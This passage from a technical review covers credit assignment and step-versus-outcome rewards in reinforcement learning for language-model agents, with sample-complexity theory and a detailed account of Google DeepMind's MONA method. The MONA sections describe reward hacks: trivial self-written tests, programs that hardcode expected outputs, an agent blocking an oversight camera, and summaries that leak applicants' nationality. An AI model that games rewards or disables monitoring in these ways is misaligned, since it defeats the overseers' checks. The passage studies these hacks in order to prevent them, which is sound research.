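Where no program can check progress, developers use judges. *TRCA* (2026) scores the transitions between states with rubrics and uses these scores as the main source of feedback. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026), on agents that operate graphical interfaces, multiplies a score for how well the agent carried out an action by a score for how much the surrounding group of actions contributed to the task, so an action scores highly only if both are high. Training then standardises this step score across all the sampled attempts and adds it to GRPO's usual advantage. For example,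 a very good action in a failed attempt with an advantage of −1 might have a step advantage of +2. If the step advantage has a weight of 0.3, the sum is −0.4, so training still makes the action less likely, but by less than the others. Both methods depend on the judge, which brings back the risk of reward hacking.

Other methods redistribute the final mark without a judge. *AttnSR* (2026) follows the model's attention backwards from its final response to estimate which earlier steps were relevant. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, this improved results at every checkpoint and reduced interactions with the environment by 29.9%. The benefit depended on which steps received the rewards, and accumulating step rewards over time was not enough to explain it. However, the final result determines whether the selected steps are rewarded or penalized, so a useful step in a failed attempt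 can still be penalized.

*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mixes credit for the whole episode with credit for each step. The mixture depends on how low a probability the model assigned to its own response at a step. With models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, this method had the highest average success rates of those compared on simulated household tasks and online shopping.

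These results favour step credit for long tasks more clearly than the maths experiments do. But they come from each method's own developers, and a reward that relies on one environment's acceptance checks may have no equivalent in another.

### How close step rewards come to supervised learning

Uesato and colleagues observe that supervised methods tend to be process-based and reinforcement learning tends to be outcome-based, with exceptions on both sides. Giving feedback more often doesn't by itself turn reinforcement learning into supervised learning, because a step reward only assesses the step the model tried, while a supervised example gives the right next step. How closely the training resembles supervised learning depends on what information the reward adds and how many steps it is credited to.

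| Step reward | More like supervised learning? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| PRM picks the best candidate step, then fine-tuning | Yes | The chosen step becomes a target for the cross-entropy loss |
| PRM score as a reward in PPO | Slightly | Every step gets feedback, but the model must still find good steps by sampling |
| Change in the model's own success rate | No | The expected update is the same as with the final mark |
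| Change in a prover's success rate | Partly | The prover assesses each step like a teacher, and later changes in its success don't count |
| Average mark over shared beginnings in GRPO | No | The update is identical to GRPO with final marks |
| Progress checks or judges for agents | Slightly | Feedback comes sooner, but no one supplies the right action |
| Final mark redistributed by attention or probability | No | The agent's own attempts and final result remain the only source of feedback |

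The first row is supervised learning in its loss and one-step episodes, but the model still writes the candidates. If all 96 are poor, it still learns from the best of them.

The prover's closest counterpart is the teacher in on-policy distillation, and Setlur and colleagues note that their extra term resembles earlier methods for imitating an expert. But a distillation student learns to match the tokens its teacher would write, so a weak teacher is a bad model to copy. A prover is used only to measure whether a step made the prover more likely to succeed, and a weak prover can give a more useful signal than a strong one. When a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model searched for solutions step by step, a 9-billion-parameter prover guided it better than a prover of its own size.

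## How much data one score per trajectory costs

One score for a 20-step attempt contains less information than a score for each step, so a learner needs more attempts to learn from it. The number of extra attempts depends mainly on how the steps combine into the final score. It grows moderately with the length of the attempt if the score is the sum of the steps' rewards, but it can double with every added step if one wrong step brings the score to zero.

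### Bits in a pass mark

A bit is the information in one toss of a fair coin. If attempts pass with probability $p$, a pass or fail mark carries on average

$$h(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p) \log_2 (1-p)$$

bits. This comes to 1 bit at a pass rate of 50% and 0.08 bits at 1%. When only 1% of attempts pass, a pass supplies 6.6 bits, but the other 99 marks in 100 supply just 0.014 bits each. A token in a given text supplies $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the model's probability for it. If the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.1, reading the word supplies 3.3 bits, while a mark on a guess that is right one time in ten supplies 0.47.

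Toby Ord applies this count to whole training runs in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. He estimates that each token gives the model about 3 bits of information for most of pre-training. With a single score at the end, a 10,000-token reasoning chain gives at most 0.0001 bits per token, and a million-token agent task gives at most 0.000001 bits per token. Ord concludes that the move to reinforcement learning cuts the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

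Dwarkesh Patel, in an essay for his Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), argues that the information in a score also depends on the pass rate. Scaling laws suggest that each tenfold improvement in the pass rate takes about the same amount of computation. A model that starts from one pass in 100,000 therefore spends most of its training at pass rates so low that a score carries almost no information. The gradient is also very noisy at those rates, because most batches contain no pass and an occasional pass causes a large jump.

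A mark can't contain more information than the right answer, because anyone who has the answer can mark a guess. Above a pass rate of 50%, Patel's formulas give a higher figure for the mark than for the token, but the two figures aren't comparable. At 90%, the mark's 0.47 bits is an average over passes and failures, while the token's 0.15 covers only the case where the likely answer is right.

Both writers warn against treating these ratios as measures of how much more a model learns. Ord notes that the count is an upper limit that training may not reach, and a finer score for partial success would raise it. Much of the information in text is also of little use, such as the exact wording of a hasty online comment. Patel adds that a mark bears directly on the task, whereas ordinary text rarely contains the reasoning and corrections that a model needs to learn. The parity experiments showed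 that a few marks can achieve a lot when the model only has to find out which of two formats gives correct answers. Ord guesses that the shortage of bits mainly limits how broadly a model improves, rather than how well it does on the tasks it trains on.

### Coverage

The number of trajectories a learner needs also depends on which trajectories it sees. Much of the theory concerns the offline case, in which the learner gets a fixed set of $n$ trajectories from a sampler $\mu$ and can't try anything new. It then has no evidence about steps that the data don't contain. Coverage describes how well the data include the steps that a good policy $\pi$ would take. The usual measure is

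$$C = \max_{t, s, a} \frac{\Pr_\pi(s_t = s,\, a_t = a)}{\Pr_\mu(s_t = s,\, a_t = a)},$$

which theorists call state-action concentrability. A small $C$ means good coverage.

Suppose a task has 20 two-way choices, and the state is just the number of choices made so far. The good policy always picks the better option, while the sampler picks either option with equal probability. Each step of the good policy occurs in half of the sampled trajectories, so $C = 2$. But the good policy's complete trajectory occurs on average only once in $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ samples.

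*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that when a trajectory's score is the sum of its step rewards and the learner sees only that score, it is enough for the data to cover the individual steps the good policy takes. The data doesn't have to include complete trajectories like that policy's. The same coverage is usually enough when the learner sees a reward for every step, because it can then evaluate each step separately.

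### Recovering step rewards from totals

Their method splits the data in two. On the first half, the learner fits a reward function by least squares, so that the predicted step rewards add up to the observed totals $R_i$:

$$\hat r = \arg\min_r \sum_i \Big(R_i - \sum_{t=1}^{H} r(s_t^i, a_t^i)\Big)^2.$$

It then fills in step rewards on the second half and runs any offline algorithm that expects them.

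Suppose a solution begins with A or B, reaches the same intermediate state either way, and ends with C or D. In the data, the total reward is 1.0 for A and C, 0.6 for A and D, and 0.7 for B and C. Replacing C with D lowers the total by 0.4, so the total for B and D must be 0.3, even if that combination never appears in the data.

The totals determine the separate rewards only up to shaping. For example, adding 0.1 to both A and B and subtracting 0.1 from both C and D fits the data equally well and does no harm. An error in A but not B would make at least one total wrong, because no single correction to C could fix A + C without changing B + C. The paper's central lemma extends this reasoning to long trajectories.

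If totals lie between 0 and 1 and the true reward function is among $K$ candidates, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the error in a policy's estimated value is at most of the order of

$$H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C \ln(K/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The number of trajectories needed for a given accuracy therefore grows no faster than $H^3$, rather than exponentially. Jia and colleagues conclude that any gap between outcome and process supervision in practice probably comes from the algorithms. But $H^3$ is 8,000 for 20 steps and a billion for 1,000, so the gap could still be large under this bound.

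The example works because A and B lead to the same state. In a language model, the context contains every earlier token, so two different openings never lead to the same context. Covering the final steps therefore means covering complete trajectories, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge when they discuss direct preference optimisation. If each state in the 20-choice task recorded all the earlier choices, $C$ would rise from 2 to over a million. A reward model could reduce the data needed by treating equivalent contexts alike, such as two derivations of the same equation, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that a neural network will learn to do so.

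### The advantage as a step reward

A developer who can sample continuations has another way to get step rewards. Choose any policy $\mu$, however weak. Its Q-function $Q^\mu(s, a)$ is the reward it expects to collect after taking step $a$ in context $s$, including the reward for $a$ itself, and its advantage is $A^\mu = Q^\mu - V^\mu$. For every policy $\pi$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H} A^\mu(s_t, a_t)\Big] = J(\pi) - J(\mu).$$

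Since $J(\mu)$ is fixed, the policy that maximises the sum of these advantages also maximises the original reward. The intermediate terms cancel, just as they do when the changes in a prover's chance of success from step to step add up to the final mark minus a baseline.

Using $Q^\mu$ itself as the step reward can change which policy is best. In the counterexample by Jia and colleagues, the first step leads left or right and earns no reward. The second step offers a choice between rewards of 1 and 0 on the left, and between 2/3 and 1/2 on the right. The policy $\mu$ goes left, and would take the lower reward on either side. The table compares the better route on each side.

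| Route | True reward | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, then 1 | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Right, then 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

A policy trained on Q-values would take the right-hand route and lose a third of the reward. The first step gets credit for the 1/2 that $\mu$ would earn on the right, and the second step's reward then counts in full as well. Some automatic graders use step success rates as rewards, which causes the same double counting, although training with such graders has still raised maths scores.

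The guarantee for advantages is sensitive to errors in estimating them. If the root-mean-square error of the estimates is $e$, the loss can reach $2H\sqrt{C}\,e$. For $H = 20$ steps, $C = 2$ and $e = 0.01$, that is 0.57. The theorem also assumes that each step gets credit for all the later advantages, so it doesn't cover progress rewards, which leave them out.

### The price of a single label

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, work out how the cost depends on length when the score is a sum. Their algorithm fits step rewards to the totals and estimates values from them at the same time. Where the data leave room for doubt, it assumes the less favourable possibility, which discourages the policy from relying on steps that the data barely cover. Step rewards lie between 0 and 1, so totals can reach $H$. Up to logarithmic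 factors, the policy's expected reward falls short of the best by at most

$$H^2 \sqrt{\frac{C}{n}}.$$

Getting within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy therefore takes about $H^4 C/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories. On the same scale, the earlier result by Jia and colleagues would require $H^5$ in place of $H^4$. Ren and Xie also prove that no algorithm can improve on $H^4$ in the worst case. An older lower bound for learning from step rewards is about $H^3/\varepsilon^2$, so they put the increase from having only one label per trajectory at a factor of $H$ in the number of trajectories. For a fixed number of trajectories, the error is larger by a factor of $\sqrt H$.

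One score per trajectory requires more data because of noise, as a version of their hardest task shows. At each of 20 two-way choices, the better option earns a mark of 1 with probability 0.55 and the worse option with probability 0.45. The sampler again picks between the options by coin toss. The learner judges a choice by comparing the average score of the trajectories that took each option. The table gives the number of trajectories at which the difference between these averages would be three times its standard error.

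| Feedback | Difference between the options | Standard deviation | Trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mark for each step | 0.1 | 0.5 | 900 |
| The sum of the 20 marks | 0.1 | 2.24 | 18,000 |
| One pass or fail, with probability equal to the average mark | 0.005 | 0.5 | 360,000 |

Adding up the marks means the task needs 20 times as much data, because the other 19 marks act as noise. With a single pass or fail, it needs 400 times as much, because one choice also changes the pass rate by only half a point. Ren and Xie use a pass-or-fail label like this in their proof, so this task needs $H^2$ times as much data. They report a smaller factor, $H$, because they compare the worst task for single labels with a different task that is hard even with step rewards.

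The error bound has the same $H^2$ rate when the labels only record which of two trajectories people prefer, but it also contains a constant that depends on the range of possible total rewards. In the standard logistic preference model with its scale set to 1, totals between 0 and 20 multiply the number of trajectories the bound requires by about a billion. When one trajectory is far better than another, people almost always prefer it, so their choice gives little information about the size of the difference.

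*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) analyses how to train a verifier, a model that recognises faulty reasoning. It derives that, under a condition it calls chain non-redundancy, training with outcome labels takes about $H/\ln H$ times as many examples as training with step labels, where $H$ is the number of steps. For 20 steps the formula gives 6.7, which matches the ratio measured on 20-step chains. A match at one chain length can't establish the formula, and the measurement is also compatible with the polynomial bound by Jia and colleagues.

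### When every step has to be right

Now suppose that each of the 20 choices has one right option and that a trajectory scores 1 only if all 20 choices are right. The score is then the product of the step marks. Only one of the 1,048,576 possible sequences succeeds, and 100,000 coin-toss trajectories have a 9% chance of including it. If they don't, every score is 0, and the learner has ruled out at most 100,000 sequences.

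Step marks would reveal the answer after one trajectory, since a 1 confirms the option taken and a 0 means the other option is right. A score that counted the right choices would reveal it after about 20 suitably varied trajectories. Identifying one sequence among $2^{20}$ takes 20 bits, which is exactly what 20 step marks provide. A pass or fail mark on a random sequence provides only 0.00002 bits, so the learner needs about a million of them.

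Ren and Xie prove that for any offline learner there is a task of this kind on which its expected shortfall is at least

$$\frac14\left(1 - \frac{n}{2^{H-1}}\right).$$

With 20 steps, keeping the shortfall below 1/8 takes more than 262,144 trajectories, and each additional step doubles that number. Coverage of the steps is still good ($C = 2$), so the difficulty comes entirely from how the score combines them.

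Ren and Xie measure this difficulty with a coefficient, $\kappa$. For two candidate reward functions, they add up the squared differences in step rewards and divide by the squared difference in final scores, with both quantities averaged over the sampler's data. $\kappa$ is the largest value this ratio takes for any pair of candidates. Suppose two candidates disagree about the right option at all 20 steps. If the score is a sum, the ratio is $20/20 = 1$. If every step has to be right, the final scores differ on only two of the 1,048,576 sequences, and the ratio is about 10 million. Ren and Xie prove that the number of trajectories needed stays polynomial when $\kappa$ and a similar coefficient for the value calculations are moderate. Their proof also requires that the learner know the rule that combines the step rewards, and that the rule allow values to be computed backwards from the end.

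Letting the learner choose what to try doesn't solve the problem in general. Trying the 20-choice sequences one at a time would still take about half a million attempts on average. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that existing algorithms can easily solve some tasks with step rewards that are fundamentally harder when the only feedback comes at the end.

### Proofs, programs and pre-trained models

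One invalid step invalidates a proof, and one wrong line can make a program fail every test, so a nearly correct answer may earn no reward, as in the 20-choice task. Emadi (2026) points out in *The Critical Horizon* that maximising the number of correct steps can therefore produce solutions that are mostly right but useless. In a small test on GSM8K, 8 of 50 reasoning chains scored at least 0.8 for their steps but reached the wrong answer.

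Maximising the chance that every step is right can instead make the gradient very small. If each of $H$ steps succeeds independently with probability $p$, the gradient of $p^H$ is $p^{H-1}$ times the gradient of $Hp$, the expected number of correct steps. For 100 steps at 95% accuracy, this factor is about 0.006. Emadi suggests starting with the sum of the step scores and gradually moving to their product as accuracy improves.

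Some assumptions behind the exponential bound look doubtful for a pre-trained language model, most importantly that the sampler chooses each step by coin toss. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 20 steps without error in 36% of attempts, so keeping only the correct solutions leaves plenty to train on. Length still matters, because at the same accuracy only one 200-step attempt in 28,500 succeeds. Raising the accuracy to 99% per step would increase the success rate at 200 steps to 13%.

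In the proof, knowing the right option at one step also reveals nothing about the other steps, but a language model can learn a method on short problems and use it on long ones. A theorem often has many valid proofs, and a program can earn partial credit by passing some of its tests. A model may also find the mistake when it rereads a failed proof, whereas the learner in the theorem sees only the score. None of this helps much if a problem requires a step that the model almost never writes.

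The positive results require the set of candidates to contain the true step rewards. Ren and Xie also need a set of value functions that can at least approximately represent the results of their value updates. It is hard to know whether a large neural network meets these conditions.

### How far apart step checks can be

A developer who doesn't have the resources to score every step can still check the solution at a few points. Emadi calculates how far apart these checks can be when each step makes the effects of earlier ones harder to detect.

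Suppose a partial solution is either sound or faulty, and each new step has a 5% chance of making a sound solution faulty or a faulty one sound. If one solution is sound and another is faulty, their chances of being sound $k$ steps later differ by $0.9^k$. That is 35 percentage points after 10 steps and half a percentage point after 50. The number of final scores needed to detect a difference is proportional to the inverse square of that difference, so it grows by a factor of $1/0.81$ with each additional step.

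In the general formula, $\eta$ is the largest share of the statistical signal that can survive a step (0.81 in the example), and $\Delta^2$ is the strength of the signal at the start. With $n$ final marks, the earliest step that a test can judge lies about

$$H_{\text{crit}} = \frac{\ln(n \Delta^2)}{\ln(1/\eta)}$$

steps before the end. Emadi calls this distance the critical horizon. With a million marks and $\Delta^2 = 0.1$, it is about 110 steps for $\eta = 0.9$ and 32 steps for $\eta = 0.7$. Ten times as many marks would add only 22 steps at $\eta = 0.9$.

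A check on a partial solution provides a signal about the steps just before it, as a final score does for the last steps, so no gap between checks should exceed the critical horizon. If the signal fades at a constant rate, even spacing minimises the longest gap. A 1,000-step solution then needs 9 checks at $\eta = 0.9$ and 31 at $\eta = 0.7$. If the rate varies, the best schedule places each check as late as possible for the amount of data available, so checks are closer together where the signal fades fastest. The critical horizon grows only with the logarithm of $n$, so keeping the amount of data polynomial in $H$ requires a number of checks at least proportional to $H/\ln H$.

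In simulated 20-step chains with three checks, even spacing gave a worst-case error 40 to 47% lower than the other schedules tested. The simulation followed the model's assumptions, so it confirms the calculation but doesn't show that language models behave this way. Emadi leaves estimating $\eta$ from data to future work, so the spacings above are meant as examples rather than recommendations.

The paper also argues that sampling more continuations gives limited relief. If the results of $W$ continuations have a correlation of $\rho$, they are worth only

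$$W_{\text{eff}} = \frac{W}{1 + (W-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. At $\rho = 0.2$, even 500 continuations count as 5, and on GSM8K Emadi measured a correlation of about 0.49. However, continuations that a fixed model draws independently from the same context are independent, so this limit doesn't apply to estimating the success rate of one particular step. It applies to averages across different problems or openings, where some starting points are easier than others.

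Emadi reconciles these results with the polynomial bound by Jia and colleagues by noting that coverage in deep reasoning can get exponentially worse with length, which puts such cases outside their theorem. The signal bound applies only to tests that use just the final marks. A learner that could tell which partial solutions are equivalent could do better in the example. It would learn from nearly complete solutions that sound ones pass, and from neighbouring steps that sound ones usually stay sound. It could then combine the two to judge much earlier steps.

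How much early steps matter depends on the task. If a mistake 50 steps from the end lowers the pass rate by half a percentage point, finding it would hardly improve the final answers, although it would matter to a reader who wants sound reasoning. If no later step can repair the mistake, it lowers the pass rate by the full probability that the remaining steps are all correct. For 50 steps, that probability is 8% at 95% accuracy per step and 61% at 99%, so the final score provides more information about early steps as the model gets better at later ones.

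## Optimising each step without regard to later steps

When the reward is imperfect, passing credit from a late result back to earlier steps also reinforces steps that only made the result look good. Some reward hacks depend on such steps. For example, an agent might disable a check and benefit from its absence several steps later. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind propose deliberately blocking this credit, using a method called myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Training rewards each step for its immediate result and for an overseer's judgement of its prospects, and ignores what happens afterwards.

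On-policy distillation often uses a discount factor ($\gamma$) of 0 for convenience. By contrast, *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) describes the typical setup for agents as a single reward at the end of the task with $\gamma = 1$.

### The two objectives

A step here is a whole action, such as a turn of dialogue or a complete program. In context $s_t$, ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action that maximises

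$$r_t + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=t+1}^{H} \gamma^{k-t} r_k\Big],$$

while MONA looks for the action that maximises

$$r^I_t + r^A_t,$$

where $r^I_t$ is the immediate reward and $r^A_t$ is the overseer's approval. The tokens within a step still share the step's whole reward, so training is short-sighted only between steps. Ordinary training on human preferences already comes close to this, co-author David Lindner says in an interview with Filan (2025), because it usually optimises a single response.

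Suppose a model first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. A grader scores the tests, and the program's score is the fraction of those tests it passes. The grader's score counts a tenth as much as the program's score, as in the paper's experiment, but the scores here are invented.

| Tests | Reward for the tests | Reward for the program | Credit for the tests, ordinary RL | Credit for the tests, MONA |
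|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.09 | 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| Trivial | 0.08 | 1.0 | 1.08 | 0.08 |

Ordinary training favours trivial tests, although the grader scores thorough ones slightly higher. A stricter grader couldn't reverse this, because its score adds at most 0.1 and trivial tests raise the later reward by 0.4. Under MONA, the program's reward doesn't affect how the model is trained to write tests. The grader therefore only has to score trivial tests a little lower, and doesn't have to recognise them as part of a trick.

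Farquhar and colleagues prove the general point using a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it influences. Training creates an incentive to use an action to control a variable if a path runs from the action, through that variable, to a reward credited to the action. In ordinary reinforcement learning, such paths run through every later context and reward, whereas in MONA they end at the current step.

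One of the remaining paths leads to the overseer's approval, so the model can still gain reward by making a step look better than it is. It can also cheat within a step. A chatbot that flatters its user does both in a single response, and MONA does not prevent this. The team argues that single-step cheating is usually easier to detect and less harmful, since one step offers fewer ways to mislead the overseer.

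### Writing tests, then code

For the main experiment, Farquhar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on 649 short Python problems and held back 500 for evaluation. They told the model in the prompt that it was a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at these problems to improve. For each problem, the model wrote ten tests and then a program. A second language model graded whether the tests were valid and correct, but was not instructed to check how much they covered. Ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA used the same rewards, with ten random seeds each.

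The model given ordinary training earned more measured reward than the MONA model, but its programs did worse on high-quality tests that weren't used in training. After about 500 training steps, it was writing the same trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. Later it wrote programs that always returned the same constant. The MONA model wrote more varied tests, and its program for the sorting problem called Python's sorting function.

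Cheating also occurred within the second step, where some programs listed each test input with its expected output. These programs were long, so a penalty of 0.002 per character removed the advantage of cheating. At 500 characters the penalty is one point, which equals the maximum reward for passing every test.

Filan asks why a model trained with MONA doesn't learn to write trivial tests anyway, since they are correct and easy to write. Lindner answers that the grader probably scored thorough tests slightly higher despite its instructions, and that the model wasn't inclined to write trivial ones at the start. The team didn't try a grader that rewarded only correctness. MONA therefore removed the pressure towards trivial tests, but the preference for good ones had to come from something else.

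### A camera that the agent can block

The gridworld experiment allowed longer plans. An agent on a 4 × 4 grid is meant to push one of two boxes into a hole. It earns 1 for each box it pushes in and loses 0.01 per move, with a limit of 50 moves. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push in both. Pushing in one box in 10 moves earns 0.9, while blocking the camera and pushing in both in 25 moves earns 1.75.

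The approval came from the value function of a policy that already did the task as intended. With this approval, an agent that optimised one move at a time pushed in a single box, while agents that optimised over more moves learned to block the camera. Adding noise to the approval made the one-move agent less reliable, but optimising over somewhat more moves restored good performance without hacking, even when the noise was large.

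The team also trained neural networks on the task with PPO. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final rates from DeepMind's released data and adds tests in which trained classifiers provide the approval.

| Behaviour | Ordinary RL | MONA | MONA with learned approval, best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks the camera and scores twice | 91.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Pushes in one box, as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |

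The first two columns confirm the published result without repeating the training. The last column is hard to interpret. The learned approval combined a prediction of intended behaviour with a prediction of hacking, and the run lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original. Heath points out that an agent that fails at most of what it tries has little chance to hack. The zero may therefore not reflect safe training.

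Another DeepMind test started from a policy that always blocked the camera. Training with MONA removed this behaviour, so MONA can undo the hack as well as keep an agent from discovering it. However, all of these gridworld successes relied on approval from a policy that already behaved correctly.

### Where the approval comes from

A discount factor of 0 doesn't help if the approval already includes the later result. Farquhar and colleagues showed this with invented loan applications. The applicant's nationality always matched the correct decision, while cash flow matched it 70% of the time. The model first summarised an application, with a penalty for mentioning nationality, and then decided from the summary alone. The reward was 1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, so relying on cash flow would give an average reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

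With ordinary training, the model scored above 0.4 by describing the same facts more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones. With MONA, it reached about 0.4, and changing the nationality on an application made no difference. The team then replaced the approval with the result a frozen model obtained by making the decision from the summary. The tone of the summaries began to depend on nationality again, although no reward from the second step was passed back to the first.

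Math-Shepherd's step labels and the prover's scores in *Rewarding Progress* also depend on final answers, so they would undo MONA's protection even at a discount factor of 0. If the approval equalled the model's own expected future reward, MONA would be ordinary reinforcement learning. The paper ranks the possible sources of approval roughly from safest to least safe:

| Source of approval | What it may reward by mistake |
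|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves | Little, but it also rejects steps that only the agent could build on |
| The overseer judges how useful the step is if the agent continues | Steps that merely seem useful |
| A prediction market or research team makes the forecast | Hacks that the forecasters expect to pay off |
| The overseer actually finishes the task | Hacks that the agent can nudge the overseer into completing |
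| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Hacks that work in the simulator |
| The agent finishes the task in reality | Any hack, as in ordinary reinforcement learning |

The experiments with language models used the second kind. Filan points out that foresight becomes dangerous when an overseer foresees a step's good result but not the bad way it comes about. An overseer who foresees neither has no reason to approve the step, and one who foresees both will reject it. Lindner considers the dangerous case less likely than the other two, but agrees that a prediction market could produce it.

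### What the learner gives up

MONA's main drawback is that the model can't learn a plan if the overseer doesn't foresee its value. Suppose one step looks unpromising but leads to a final reward of 1, while a more familiar step leads to 0.6. If the overseer gives the first step 0.2 and the second 0.5, the model learns to take the familiar step. The paper's example is move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. Filan doubts the example because Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it. He suggests training a Go program on the judgement of a good amateur to see how far it could surpass its overseer.

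A MONA policy could surpass the overseer to some extent. If the approval for a step is the reward an expert would collect by taking over after it, a perfectly optimised MONA policy does at least as well as the expert in every context, as measured by the original reward. It takes the best step the expert can recognise, even if the expert would not have thought of it. This relies on judging being easier than doing, which was also the proposed explanation for why separate reward models help.

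Optimising over a few steps is a possible compromise, but the trade-off between safety and performance doesn't vary smoothly with the horizon. Farquhar and colleagues construct a three-step task in which looking one step ahead earns 91 and looking two steps ahead earns −91. In practice, they advise making each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately. In January 2025 they didn't recommend MONA for existing systems and thought better monitoring should be tried first.

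### Replies and later work

Farquhar, Lindner and Shah answer several objections in a blog post also called *MONA*. One commenter expected the agent to learn actions that impress the judge but accomplish nothing. The reply was that an overseer who sees the history and each action's immediate effect can correct most mistakes. If the overseer wrongly approves a click on a restaurant's menu, they can approve going back at the next step. The agent might be inefficient, but not useless.

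The post also acknowledges that removing the incentive for a behaviour doesn't guarantee that the behaviour won't occur. A step that earns approval on its own merits may happen to set up a hack. The model might also develop long-term goals that training never rewarded, and use a single step to commit itself to pursuing them later. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* considers models that come to pursue whatever reinforces their current action, which in ordinary training is the discounted sum of later rewards. MONA would shorten that sum to one step, but this doesn't ensure that the model's goals extend only one step ahead.

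*Behaviorist RL Reward Functions Lead to Scheming* (2025) rejects MONA mainly because of doubts about how capable the resulting systems would be. A reply to that post argues that hidden power-seeking increases reward only if its benefits arrive within the period that the reward covers, which was then short even in ordinary training. That period has grown as developers train agents on tasks with many turns, a shift that *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) traces. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) says that reward hacking may become more pronounced on such tasks, but leaves studying them to future work.

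The evidence for MONA still comes from environments that its developers built to make hacking easy to see. In a fourth environment, two agents bid in a series of auctions. Under ordinary training, the agents tried colluding but never settled on it, so MONA had no lasting hack to prevent. Lindner told Filan that the follow-up he most wanted was a test in a realistic setting.

### Frequent rewards and the label "reinforcement learning"

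These results bear on a wider argument among alignment researchers. It involves two compatible positions, and some researchers hold both. The first is that frequent, local rewards are safer than a single distant one. If a simulated robot is rewarded only for carrying a full cup across a building, training reinforces any behaviour that gets it there, including one that exploits a bug in the simulator. If every movement is scored, far fewer behaviours do well, and developers can better predict what training will produce. The second position is that the label "reinforcement learning" is a poor guide to safety, because a suitable reward makes the gradient identical to the supervised one, as in the Canberra example. On this view, safety depends on how much freedom the model has during training to find unintended solutions.

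The MONA experiments show that frequent rewards aren't enough to prevent reward hacking. In both language experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning received the same per-step rewards as MONA and still learned the hacks. This agrees with the theory of potential-based shaping, in which adding a reward to every step can still leave a hack as the best policy. The outcome of the experiments depended on how far back rewards were credited to earlier steps. In the discussion under their post, Farquhar and colleagues treat step-by-step feedback and passing rewards backwards as largely separate choices.

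However, short-sighted training depends on frequent rewards. Without approval, the gridworld agent could solve the task only with a longer horizon, because most single moves earn no useful reward by themselves.

The second position fits the experiments better. Both versions were reinforcement learning, with the same model and rewards, and only one learned to hack over several steps. But the supervised gradient in the Canberra example required a reward that singled out the dataset's token. When the reward is for passing tests, any program that passes earns it, so a model that writes its own programs can discover the trick of listing the expected outputs, even when it optimises one step at a time. Cross-entropy training on sound human-written programs would give the model no examples of this trick to copy, but the same loss would teach the trick directly if the programs came from a model that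 already used it.
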